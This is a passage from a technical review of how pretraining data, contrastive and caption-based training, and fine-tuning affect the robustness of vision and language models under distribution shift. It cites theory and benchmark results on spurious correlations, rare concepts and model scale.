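A simple calculation shows why the breadth of the data should matter. Let p_pre(x) and p_test(x) be the probabilities of input x in pretraining and in the test, and err(x) the chance that the model gets x wrong. If the right answers are the same in both,

test error = Σ p_pre(x) · [p_test(x) / p_pre(x)] · err(x) ≤ C · (pretraining error)

where C is the largest value of the ratio p_test / p_pre.

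Suppose 10% of the pretraining images are renditions and the test consists entirely of the same sorts of renditions. Then C is 10, and a model with 3% error in pretraining has at most 30% error on the test. If the share is 0.4%, about what Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in ImageNet with a strict classifier, C is 250 and the bound is useless because it exceeds 100%. With no renditions at all, C is infinite. Broad data keep C finite for more of the shifts that a model might meet. Adding enough irrelevant images to double the data set at most doubles C, although the dilution can reduce accuracy on the shifts that the original data covered best.

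The calculation is for the worst case and assumes that pretraining and testing involve the same task. It also measures coverage over whole inputs, so if a data set has cat sketches and dog photographs but no dog sketches, C is infinite for dog sketches. But a network could learn features that make a dog sketch resemble familiar images, so a theory of coverage has to account for features.

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, analyzed when features learned on several tasks serve a new one. In their setting, the label in task j comes from f_j(h(x)), where all tasks share the features h and each has its own final function f_j. Pretraining learns h from t tasks with n examples each. The new task then needs only its own final function, learned from m examples. Up to logarithmic factors, the error in excess of the best possible is at most on the order of

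(1/ν) · √[(C(H) + t·C(F)) / (n·t)] + √[C(F) / m]

where C(H) and C(F) measure the complexity of the possible features and final functions. The number ν is the diversity of the pretraining tasks. It compares how badly wrong features can hurt the worst possible new task with how much they hurt the pretraining tasks on average. If wrong features could go unnoticed in pretraining and still ruin a new task, ν is small.

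When the final functions are linear, ν is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the average of a_j a_jᵀ, where a_j is the vector of weights that task j gives to the features. For example, with two features, color and outline, the eigenvalue is 0.5 if one pretraining task uses only color, (1, 0), and the other uses only outline, (0, 1). If the second task instead uses color and a fifth as much outline, (1, 0.2), the eigenvalue falls to about 0.01, which makes the pretraining term of the bound about 50 times as large. If neither task uses outline, the eigenvalue is 0 and the bound gives no guarantee, however many pretraining examples there are.

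The gain can be large when ν is not small. For logistic regression with d input dimensions, where only r combinations of them matter, learning a task alone gives an error of order √(d/m), while plentiful, diverse pretraining gives an error of order √(r/m). If d is 1,000 and r is 10, the new task needs about a hundredth as many labeled examples for the same error.

Unlike the theorem on starting weights, this one attributes the benefit of pretraining to diversity. That fits a result from Ramanujan and colleagues, who found that merging ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 17 broad classes removed much of the benefit. Broad labels require fewer distinctions, so they test fewer features. But Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that all tasks, including the new one, draw their inputs from the same distribution, and that the new task comes with labels. Their bound therefore covers new tasks on the same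 kind of images. Under covariate shift, the task stays the same but the inputs change, so the bound supports the claim about robustness only by analogy.

Later theory has applied the idea of coverage to transformers that learn in context, meaning they infer a task from examples in their prompt. *Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) uses the same notion of diversity. With few pretraining tasks, even unlimited examples of each may not help much on a new task. In the paper's experiments, transfer worked better when the new task was closer to the pretraining tasks. The model may also fail on prompts longer than any it saw in pretraining. The guarantees in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) hold only if every test task could have occurred in pretraining.

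*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) bounds the error of a sequence predictor when the test weights the possible data sources differently from training. In fine-tuning with replay, which keeps some of the original data in the mixture, the bound covers both the new task and the original distribution. If 20% of the mixture is new data and 80% is old, the ratio C of test weight to training weight is at most 5 for the new distribution and 1.25 for the old one. Without replay, the data don't bound the error on old inputs that are missing from the new data.

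### How contrastive training links domains

A sketch of a clock and a photograph of one have few pixels in common, so something in training must lead a network to represent them alike. In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that contrastive methods such as SimCLR can do this by training the network to match altered copies of the same image. In their setting, a model pretrains on unlabeled sketches and photographs, learns classes from labeled sketches only, and must then classify photographs.

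A copy may keep only 8% of the picture, and recoloring removes much of its style, so an altered clock photograph can look like an altered clock sketch. The theory represents this as links between images, whose strength is the probability that the two are altered copies of one original:

- ρ links images of the same class and domain.
- α links the same class across domains, such as a clock sketch and a clock photograph.
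- β links different classes in the same domain.
- γ links images that differ in both, such as a clock sketch and a butterfly photograph.

For four images and a version of the contrastive loss that can be analyzed exactly, a network with k features learns the k strongest patterns (eigenvectors) in the 4 × 4 table of links. The last two columns give the patterns' relative strengths for ρ = 0.5, β = 0.2, γ = 0.1 and two values of α.

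| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Strength | α = 0.2 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | ρ + α + β + γ | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | ρ + β − α − γ | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Class | + | − | + | − | ρ + α − β − γ | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + | ρ + γ − α − β | 0.20 | 0.35 |

A network with three features drops the weakest pattern. When α is 0.2, it drops the mixed pattern, and a classifier trained on sketches tells clocks from butterflies by the class pattern. That pattern is the same for photographs, so the classifier gets every photograph right. When α is 0.05, the network drops the class pattern instead. The classifier then relies on the mixed pattern, whose signs are reversed for photographs, and gets every photograph wrong. The condition for success is that α and β both exceed γ, with ρ larger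 than either. Shen and colleagues proved a general version for many classes with random links. Its error bound shrinks as the number of images grows and as the gap between γ and the other links widens.

In this account, pretraining can help even if the network's features reveal which domain an image came from. On DomainNet, a classifier identified the domain from contrastive features with 8% error, compared with 14% for features from a method that trains the network to conceal the domain. The two methods had similar accuracy on the target domain, at 44.9% and 45.8% respectively, while standard training reached 37.7%. Adding unlabeled images from other DomainNet domains to the pretraining data raised the contrastive model's accuracy to 51.7%. This is a direct benefit of more varied pretraining data, although the dataset also grew.

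The theory also fits differences among pairs of domains. Shen and colleagues estimated each link by how often a classifier confused the two kinds of image, and the ratios α/γ and β/γ explained 78% of the variation in gains across 12 pairs. However, the fit had two free exponents for those 12 points. Better evidence comes from an experiment that changed the pretraining data for Living-17, a set of animal photographs with a shift between subtypes. Pretraining only on images whose domain was easiest to identify, which removes those that bridge the two domains, lowered target accuracy by 4 to 16% compared with random subsets of the same size.

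The result on Living-17 supports the suspicion that the ambiguous pictures Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed from LAION help link renditions to photographs. According to the theory of contrastive connectivity, renditions of any subject help because they teach the network a domain pattern separate from class. However, the theory requires unlabeled images of the target domain in pretraining, so it does not apply to styles absent from the web. The separation is also only partial in practice. On DomainNet, the direction that distinguished classes in one domain had an average cosine similarity of 0.19 with the corresponding direction in the other. This is well above the 0.02 between class and domain directions, but far below 1.

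*Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) adds a term for how far the average features of each class have moved since pretraining. When a network pretrained on CIFAR-10 was tested on corrupted copies of those images, its accuracy fell roughly linearly as the averages moved farther. Stronger corruption would both move the averages and lower accuracy, so the test can't show that the movement caused the drop.

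### Can captions add robustness?

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, argue that CLIP's robustness comes from its loss and captions as well as its varied images. They proved this for linear image and text networks with a simplified loss. In that setting, the similarity of an image and a text is a weighted sum over pairs of image and text features, and each pair's weight is the covariance of the two features in the training data.

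Suppose that most cows in the training images stand on grass and most camels on sand. Animals vary in appearance much more than grass and sand do, so in the model the animal feature is +1 for cows and −1 for camels plus noise with variance 1, while the background feature is close to +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Since captions describe each animal's particular appearance, the variance in appearance adds to the covariance, and the animal feature gets a weight of 1 + 1 = 2, compared with about 1 for the background.

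For a cow on sand, the score averages 2 − 1 = 1 with a standard deviation of 2, so it is positive (correct) 69% of the time. On grass, the score averages 3 and is correct 93% of the time. When the background is unrelated to the animal, overall accuracy is therefore 81%, close to the best possible, about 84%. A classifier trained on the same images with labels scores at most 67%, and at most 33% on animals in the unusual setting, because the steadier background is easier to learn.

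Captions can also carry information from one class to another. If every picture labeled "tree" shows green leaves, a classifier trained on labels learns to treat green as a feature of trees. Captions that mention bare trees behind a wolf or a ski slope correct this. This mechanism needs many classes. In one example, where the misleading feature is ten times as strong as the true one and features appear in other classes at a third of their strength, the proof requires more than about 3,600. The captions must also mention enough of these details, and the advantage disappears if they contain only the class name.

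These results conflict with the earlier experiments, in which captions gave no consistent advantage over labels. Part of the conflict comes from the theory's assumption that captions give the model information that labels don't. The titles and tags of Flickr photographs may contain little of this information. If so, the null result on ImageNet-Captions was due to poor captions, which would agree with the 2022 study by Santurkar and colleagues that found descriptive captions helpful. Labels for every detail in a picture might work as well as captions, so the proofs don't show that language itself matters.

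Experiments by Xue and colleagues on real images give the theory limited support. On two sets of captioned photographs, CLIP training gave more robust models than label training at a given reference accuracy, and replacing captions with labels reduced the robustness. But in these comparisons they trained only a small network on top of frozen pretrained encoders. The CLIP models also had lower reference accuracy, so the two groups were about equally accurate under shift.

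DINOv3's results show that captions are not necessary in general, but the theory makes it plausible that detailed captions help when the images alone are misleading. Measuring how often that happens at web scale would require training networks from scratch on the same images with captions of varying detail.

### Estimating robustness from features and weights

If pretraining leaves a lasting trace in a network, one might use that trace to predict the network's robustness before any shifted data exist. Three studies from 2026 attempt this. The most ambitious theory is in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (Bae, Yoo and colleagues, 2026). It uses the stable rank of the network's features on reference data, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. Squared singular values of 4, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.5, while three equal ones give 3.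 Their theorem is that, of two versions of a network, the one with the higher stable rank loses more accuracy under shift.

The theorem assumes much of what we would want to explain. The two versions must differ mainly by added variation in many weak directions, their features must undergo the same random disturbance, and the margins of correctly classified examples must cluster around a value determined by the singular values. Under those assumptions, the added weak directions lead to both higher stable rank and greater loss. Bae and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't imply that arbitrary changes in stable rank cause fragility.

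In practice, they use statistics of the weights in place of the features. Across all 116 models, which included text, image and protein models, the best single statistic had an absolute correlation of only 0.25 with the loss under shift. When they split the models into 15 groups by network design and pretraining method and chose a statistic for each group, the average correlation was 0.82 and the statistic ordered 92% of pairs correctly.

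Most of this correlation comes from overfitting. Bae and colleagues selected the statistic for each group using the same models they scored it on, and the direction of its relationship with robustness differs between groups. Many groups are also very small. If seven statistics were unrelated to robustness and to one another, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one reached a correlation of 0.8 in a group of five models. Bae and colleagues used theory to narrow the candidates, which lowers this chance. They also left out at least four models because these broke a group's pattern. The number of parameters, which requires no theory, had an average correlation of 0.69 and matched or beat the chosen statistic in six groups.

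They made some predictions in advance, recording the statistic and its direction before testing new families of models. The direction held in all three completed cases, but two of these compared only two models each, where a guess is right half the time. In one of those two, a pair of protein models, the recorded verdict for the larger model was "fragile", but it turned out to be the most robust in the combined set. The third case is stronger evidence, with a correlation of 0.82 across 11 models of brain recordings.

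An intervention on the features also gave a mixed result. Keeping only the 64 strongest directions reduced the accuracy drop under shift by 24% but retained only 87.5% of reference accuracy. With these changes, a model with 80% accuracy on reference data and 60% under shift would fall to 70% and about 55%, making it less accurate on both despite the smaller drop. In the two cases where Bae and colleagues measured stable rank before and after repairing a network's layers, the accuracy drop shrank while stable rank rose, contrary to the theorem.

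Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, found what looks like the opposite relation. They measured how many directions the features of each class spread over, counting most heavily the points that matter for classification. They compared two published sets of ImageNet weights for each of 20 network designs. The set whose features spread more tended to transfer better to new classes, even where its ImageNet accuracy was lower. Both findings can be true, because Chou and colleagues looked at spread within each class and tested on new classes, whereas the theorem concerns all features together and familiar classes under changed conditions. Together, the findings don't establish that spread is good or bad for robustness in general.

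Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared saved versions of a network from successive stages of training on CIFAR-10. A measure built from a graph of neighboring images had a rank correlation of −0.88 with accuracy under shift. The length of the feature vectors correlated about as strongly, at −0.91. Accuracy under shift generally improves during training, so anything else that changes steadily during training will correlate with it. They offer their theory as intuition and give no formal guarantee.

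*ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten methods that need some data to predict accuracy under shift, using 1,444 image models and 29 test sets. The methods worked on some shifts, such as synthetic corruptions, but none was reliable across the range of real shifts.

Even an accurate predictor of this kind would not explain why varied pretraining data help. Bae and colleagues suggest that narrow pretraining data can reverse the direction of a statistic, but they define narrow inconsistently. They call a large protein database broad because it covers many species, but call protein data narrow because proteins have an alphabet of only 20 letters. They also compare text models with protein models, which differ in much more than the diversity of their data.

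## Shifts that large-scale pretraining leaves largely unsolved

According to the theorem on starting weights, pretraining can't change how a fine-tuned model handles the kinds of input that the fine-tuning data already cover. If large networks behave the same way, no amount of pretraining will repair a bias in the fine-tuning data. Web data also have their own biases, and they lack events that happened after they were collected and subjects that few people photograph.

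### Bias in the fine-tuning data

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the prediction on real networks with four shifts that they made by altering ImageNet.

| Shift | Kind | Reference images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | In-support | All tinted, half with a color specific to their class and half at random | All tinted at random |
| Label shift | In-support | 500 classes appear a quarter as often as the other 500 | The frequencies reversed |
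| Unseen tint | Out-of-support | No tint | All tinted at random |
| Flip | Out-of-support | Upright | Upside down |

The baseline was a small vision transformer trained from scratch on each reference set. Two pretrained transformers of the same size, CLIP and AugReg (which learned from class labels), were fine-tuned on the same images. The pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on the two out-of-support shifts and close to none on the two in-support shifts. Fitting a linear probe before fine-tuning, or starting from CLIP's zero-shot classifier, did not change the in-support result.

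It also held for most strengths of the bias, but pretraining helped somewhat when 90% of the images had a spurious tint. Randomly tinted images are so rare in that reference set that they are almost a new kind of input, and a pretrained model may learn more from the few there are. Similarly, a 2020 study by Tu and colleagues found that pretraining helped language models cope with a biased data set because they generalized better from its few counterexamples.

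Natural test sets mix the two kinds of shift, since some sketches look almost photographic. To separate them, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from those of the shifted set. Its probabilities give an estimate of how typical an image x is of the reference data:

p_ref(x) / p_shifted(x) = [p(ref | x) / p(shifted | x)] · [p(shifted) / p(ref)]

The last factor corrects for the sizes of the two sets. If the sets are the same size, an image with a 10% chance of coming from ImageNet has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11. Images with a ratio below 0.2 counted as out-of-support.

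They then evaluated 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, these models had much more effective robustness on the out-of-support images than on the in-support ones, even after adjustment for image difficulty. The in-support figures are rough because only 162 sketches and 588 renditions were in-support.

On ImageNet-V2, none of the 55 models had more than 1.80 points of effective robustness, although the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on 2 billion image-text pairs. The in-support explanation doesn't fully account for this result, because the classifier put 8,080 of the 10,000 ImageNet-V2 images in the out-of-support group, and pretraining helped little there too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that the images are harder examples of familiar kinds, which would leave little for better extrapolation to fix. If so, pretraining doesn't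 necessarily help with images that this measure classifies as out-of-support.

Zero-shot CLIP does better on ImageNet-V2, at about 6 points in Fang and colleagues' round figures. This is consistent with the limit of 1.80, because all 55 models could have picked up ImageNet's biases in fine-tuning. Zero-shot CLIP skips that step, so it can be more robust even to an in-support shift. Fitting it to the data removes that advantage. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models on ImageNet images with and without misleading cues, and CLIP's effective robustness dropped significantly once a linear probe had been trained on ImageNet. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found the same effect with the spurious tint. Fine-tuning that barely changed zero-shot CLIP preserved some robustness, but accuracy was lower on both the reference and shifted images. Shi and colleagues' analysis suggests that part of the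 6 points may also come from using ImageNet as the reference set for a web-trained model.

### Removing the bias with 64 examples

If the bias is in the fine-tuning data, one remedy is to change those data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond hair from other colors. In CelebA, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a model can do well overall by using gender as a clue. The study measured robustness by accuracy on the worst-performing of four groups (blond and non-blond women and men). A CLIP model fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little effective robustness over models trained from scratch.

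They then built a tiny data set without the bias. They took 32 photographs of women, used an image-editing model to change the hair to the opposite class, and kept only the changes inside the hair region. Since each woman appears once with blond hair and once without, only hair color predicts the label.

Fine-tuning the same CLIP model on these 64 images made it accurate, and more robust than fine-tuning on all of CelebA did. Models trained from scratch on the edited images also became robust, but needed many more of them to approach the same accuracy. The pretrained model also transferred better to men, whom the edited set did not include. Pretraining thus helped the model extrapolate, while the edited data removed the shortcut. A simpler set, with equal numbers of blond and non-blond women and no editing, also worked, but less well.

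The method used more labeled data than the figure of 64 suggests. Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose the learning rate by comparing average results over 32 sets of 64 examples, drawn from a pool of 16,000 images. A team with only 64 examples would have much less information for choosing it. The task is also unusually easy to de-bias, because the misleading attribute was already known and an editing tool could change hair color alone.

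### Changes over time and underrepresented regions

A model tested on FMoW's satellite images must extrapolate in time, because the training images date from 2002 to 2012 and the test images from 2016 and 2017. The training set is also biased, with far fewer images from some regions of the world than from others. Under this shift, Koh and colleagues' standard model lost a third of its worst-region accuracy.

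To address the change of years, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ResNet-50 instead of training from scratch. To address the imbalance, they used Deep Feature Reweighting, which keeps a trained network's features and retrains only the last layer on data in which each region has equal total weight. Each remedy gave some effective robustness, and the two together gave the most. They counted a test image as corrected if a baseline model usually got it wrong and the improved model usually got it right over 64 runs. The sets of images corrected by each remedy overlapped little, and the combined model corrected most of both sets. This is stronger evidence than the accuracy gains alone that the remedies address different failures.

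It is less certain which failure the reweighting fixed. The balanced data for the last layer came from the benchmark's out-of-distribution validation set, so reweighting may also have helped with the change of years. Ramanujan and colleagues found that pretraining gave no robustness gain on FMoW. The two studies used different backbones and fine-tuning procedures, and nobody has shown which difference explains the disagreement. Pretraining is at best an unreliable remedy for the shifts in FMoW.

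FMoW is also a lenient test of change over time. CLIP came out in 2021, and the web images it learned from could well show buildings and land as they were in 2016. A stricter test would use images taken after the pretraining data were collected. When a change alters the right answer, as when a footballer moves to another team, data from before the change can only teach the old answer, and adding more of that data reinforces it. In a 2021 report on foundation models, Bommasani and colleagues also listed extrapolation across time among the failures that pretraining is unlikely to fix.

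More web data help with underrepresented regions only if the web covers those regions better than the labeled data do. Udandarao and colleagues found that the same concepts tend to be rare in every web collection. Their study did not examine regions, but the finding makes better coverage doubtful for places that few people photograph.

### Shortcuts learned from the web

Pretraining can also introduce a bias that the fine-tuning data do not have. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Salman and colleagues in which a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 remained sensitive to tennis balls, which are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10. A network trained on CIFAR-10 alone was not particularly sensitive to them.

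Web images contain many spurious correlations, such as the one between pacifiers and babies. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023), CLIP's accuracy at recognizing baby pacifiers dropped by 69.1% when the picture had no baby in it.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built CounterAnimal, a test for such associations. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, removed unclear ones and labeled the background of each. They then compared a CLIP model's accuracy across backgrounds for each animal and kept the animals for which accuracy varied by more than 5 points. For each animal, photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate form the easy group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate form the hard group. CounterAnimal has 45 animals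 and 13,100 photographs. The CLIP model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. Across all animals, it scored 67.1% on the easy photographs and 37.0% on the hard ones.

That model's drop was guaranteed because its errors defined the groups, but other CLIP models with different networks and training data also lost 9 to 24 points. Networks trained on ImageNet tended to lose less, which Wang and colleagues present as evidence that CLIP uses shortcuts that ImageNet models don't. That claim is too strong, because the ImageNet networks also lost 8 to 20 points, and a test built from CLIP's errors will favor models that make different ones. ImageNet-A has the opposite bias because it consists of a ResNet-50's errors.

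How much backgrounds matter is also disputed. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) examined which parts of each image CLIP relied on. Their method groups similar patches of an image, hides one group at a time, and records how far the similarity between the image and the class name falls. They count a wrong answer as a background error if the important patches lie mostly outside the animal. On CounterAnimal, a CLIP model got 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones wrong, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those mistakes, respectively, were background errors. Most of the others were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. By this count, background errors account for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate between the two groups.

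That is probably an underestimate. When the scores for jaguar and cheetah are close, a background can change which one the model picks, even if most of the similarity to either name comes from the animal. Results on Agarwal and colleagues' own benchmark, COVAR, also suggest an underestimate. They used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 different settings each, and the same CLIP model's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average. Yet the method attributed only 15.6% of the errors on these images to the background, or about 7 images in every 100. Either the editing also damaged the objects, or the method misses much of the influence of backgrounds.

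Cut-and-paste images avoid some of these difficulties because they put the same animals on different backgrounds. Waterbirds, for example, places cut-out birds on scenes of land or water. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognized 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. Backgrounds clearly affect CLIP's accuracy, though it stays far above chance on the unusual ones.

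In theory, training on captions can either improve robustness or fail to. In Xue and colleagues' example, detailed captions gave the animal more weight than the background. Wang and colleagues analyzed a similar linear model with a stronger background. If the animal feature has an average strength of 1 and a variance of 1, then a background of strength 1.5 or more, almost perfectly correlated with the animal in training, makes CLIP wrong on at least half the animals in unusual settings. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on images whose background color matched the object's class 80% of the time. Fine-tuning with CLIP's own objective made it no more robust than ordinary fine-tuning did, even when the captions named the background color.

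### Shortcuts in vision-language and language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, have similar weaknesses. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for them among real errors:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, of which it got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o and then human annotators picked out the errors that a misleading feature could explain, such as an umbrella in a sunny scene when the question is about the weather. This left 194.
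3. For each of these, they generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it, keeping the right answer the same.
4. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was 30 or more points more accurate without the feature.

On the generated images with the feature, OpenAI's o3 scored 50.0% and o4-mini 51.5%, the best of 15 models, while guessing would score 40.7%. On random questions from the same benchmarks, the two scored 85.5% and 82.0%. The gap comes partly from the selection, which kept only cases where some model had failed badly. Fewer than 2% of GPT-4o's errors passed the human check, so the test is better evidence that such shortcuts exist than that they are common.

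Ordinary benchmarks may conceal shortcuts, because a model can sometimes answer questions about an image without receiving it. According to a Stanford study described by The Decoder, a technology news site, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro kept 70 to 80% of their results on image benchmarks when they received no images. Scores obtained this way depend on associations between questions and answers, so a shift that breaks those associations would lower them.

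Language models show the same pattern in text. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that models associate the grammatical form of a question with its subject area, so accuracy drops when a familiar form appears in another area. The link to training data is clearest for models known to have trained on FlanV2, a collection of instructions with example answers. It is speculative for GPT-4o and Llama 4, whose training data are not public, and the study did not test reasoning models. Such errors may also be hard to spot. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, separated true from false answers almost perfectly when writing style was unrelated to the answer, but failed badly when the two were strongly correlated.

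### Subjects that the web rarely shows

Some specialist images, such as tissue slides from a particular hospital, are scarce on the web, and Udandarao and colleagues' Let It Wag! test showed that CLIP is less accurate on rare concepts. Many newer vision-language models take their image features from a frozen CLIP network, so they can have the same weakness. Qu and Xie found that these models' accuracy on questions about images also depends on how often the concepts occurred together in CLIP's training data.

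Rare images cause a further problem when the web contains many similar images with a different answer. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered familiar things in ways the web almost never shows, adding a leg to animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo and a row to a chessboard. They then asked o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to count the legs, stripes and rows. All five models answered every question about the unaltered images correctly, but their average accuracy was 17.05% on the altered images and 1.01% on birds with three legs. About three quarters of all answers matched the familiar fact, such as two legs for a bird.

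The perfect scores on unaltered images don't prove that the models can count, because they could have answered from memory alone. But simple miscounting would not produce the familiar number so consistently, and blanking out the background raised accuracy by 21 points. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning to about 40% and then declined, possibly because the models reasoned longest on the hardest questions. Stronger models have since replaced these five, so current scores may well be higher.

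### Whether larger models close the gaps

The best evidence for the view that all these failures will disappear with scale comes from CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) collected images that mislead CLIP into predicting the wrong class and found that larger versions were consistently better at telling these images apart from true members of the class. Wang and colleagues also concluded that larger CLIP models are more robust, since the drop on CounterAnimal was 20.0 points for the smallest network trained on LAION-2B, a collection of 2 billion image-text pairs, and 10.6 points for the largest.

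More accurate models tend to lose less accuracy anyway, so it is fairer to compare with ImageNet networks that score about the same on the easy photographs. All figures are percentages from Wang and colleagues' results.

| CLIP model, trained on LAION-2B | Easy | Hard | Comparable ImageNet network | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2 | 53.2 | VGG-11 | 73.4 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2 | 66.3 | ResNet-101 | 81.8 | 68.2 |
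| ViT-H/14 | 85.7 | 73.1 | ViT-B/16 | 85.0 | 75.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6 | 77.0 | ConvNeXt-S | 88.3 | 80.0 |

CLIP trails by 2 to 3 points on the hard photographs at every size. Larger models are therefore more accurate on unusual backgrounds, but these figures show no gain beyond what their general accuracy predicts. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusion also holds for effective robustness, so the choice of baseline may matter.

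Adding more data of the same kind barely reduced the drop, which went from 20.9 to 20.0 points for the ViT-B/16 when the LAION training set grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs. Curating the data helped more. For the ViT-L/14, the drop was 16.0 points with LAION-2B and 9.4 with DataComp-1B, a filtered collection about half the size, though most of this improvement also came with higher accuracy on the easy photographs.

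Results on COVAR are similar. Across the three models trained on LAION-2B, accuracy on the varied backgrounds rose from 59.7% for the ViT-L/14 to 61.6% for the ViT-bigG/14, while the share of errors that Agarwal and colleagues attribute to the background stayed at 16 to 18%. When they shrank the objects in the images, that share roughly doubled to about a third for all three models. The gap that Qu and Xie measured between usual and unusual pairs of objects also barely narrowed in larger models.

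Vision-language models give no clearer evidence that size helps. On SpuriVerse's generated images, Qwen2.5-VL scored 42.8% with 7 billion parameters and 42.4% with 32 billion. Llama 3.2 scored 42.6% with 11 billion and 38.1% with 90 billion, although the larger version was 5 points better on ordinary questions. These are only two pairs of models, all older than the current generation. Size does seem to help with rare concepts, since the gap on Let It Wag! was smaller for larger CLIP models.

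Changing the training examples had a much larger effect than changing the size. Yang, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on generated images with misleading features, then tested it on original questions with other kinds of misleading features. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, though on only about 25 questions. It also became about 14 points less accurate on ordinary questions, where the shortcuts had often led to the right answer.

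## How fine-tuning loses pretrained robustness

Fine-tuning usually raises a pretrained model's reference accuracy and often lowers its effective robustness. Radford and colleagues' linear probe on CLIP was an early example. A larger backbone doesn't prevent this. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021) reports results for two sizes of BASIC, a CLIP-like model, fine-tuned on increasing numbers of labeled ImageNet images. More labels raised the smaller BASIC-M's accuracy on ImageNet and its average accuracy on five shifted test sets, but lowered the larger BASIC-L's accuracy under shift.

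### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured effective robustness after every pass over the fine-tuning data. They used networks pretrained on class labels from ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k or JFT, Google's private collection of 300 million images. They fine-tuned these networks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and tested them on CIFAR-10.1 (a newly collected test set modeled on CIFAR-10), ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

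The effective robustness of pretrained models rose early in fine-tuning, then declined. Networks trained from random weights never had a significant amount. By the end of fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large model pretrained on JFT had lost all its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 but kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

Effective robustness can fall during fine-tuning even as accuracy under shift rises. Andreassen and colleagues' trend line predicts ImageNet-V2 accuracy β(x) from ImageNet accuracy x as logit(β(x)) = 0.92 · logit(x) − 0.49. Suppose a model scores 70% on ImageNet and 62% on ImageNet-V2 halfway through fine-tuning, and 85% and 75% at the end. The line predicts 57% and then 75% on ImageNet-V2, so effective robustness falls from 5 points to 0. The finished model is still the better choice for anyone who only needs accuracy on ImageNet-V2. Fine-tuning lost the extra 5 points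 that the model would have had if it had stayed as far above the line.

The peak was higher for larger networks and for networks pretrained on more JFT data, though the gains from more data leveled off at the largest amounts, perhaps because every network trained for the same number of steps. Adding a stage of ImageNet training between ImageNet-21k and CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about a point.

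When its robustness peaked, a pretrained model also differed from standard models in its predictions. For 4.8% of the ImageNet test images, no standard model predicted the right class. The best pretrained model got 237 of these right, about a tenth, and Andreassen and colleagues found no pattern among those 237. After full fine-tuning, its predictions were much closer to those of standard models.

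Preventing a network from forgetting its pretraining task is evidently not enough to keep it robust on the new one. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet dropped from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet while it learned CIFAR-10. When Andreassen and colleagues mixed ImageNet images back into the fine-tuning data, the network kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet, but its effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 did not improve. Fine-tuning with ImageNet's class names and changing the order of easy and hard examples didn't help either.

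Ramanujan and colleagues found neither the rise nor the fall in robustness on iWildCam. Through 12 passes over the wildlife photographs, their ImageNet-pretrained networks scattered around the trend line for fully fine-tuned models of the same kind. That line lies well above the one for models trained from scratch, so the networks kept the benefit of pretraining to the end. The pretraining data can't explain the disagreement, because ImageNet-pretrained networks did show the rise and fall on CIFAR-10. The kind of shift may matter more. Robustness vanished on ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles the fine-tuning data, but partly survived on renditions and odd viewpoints. The new cameras and scenery in iWildCam are probably closer to the latter.

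### How a new final layer distorts the features

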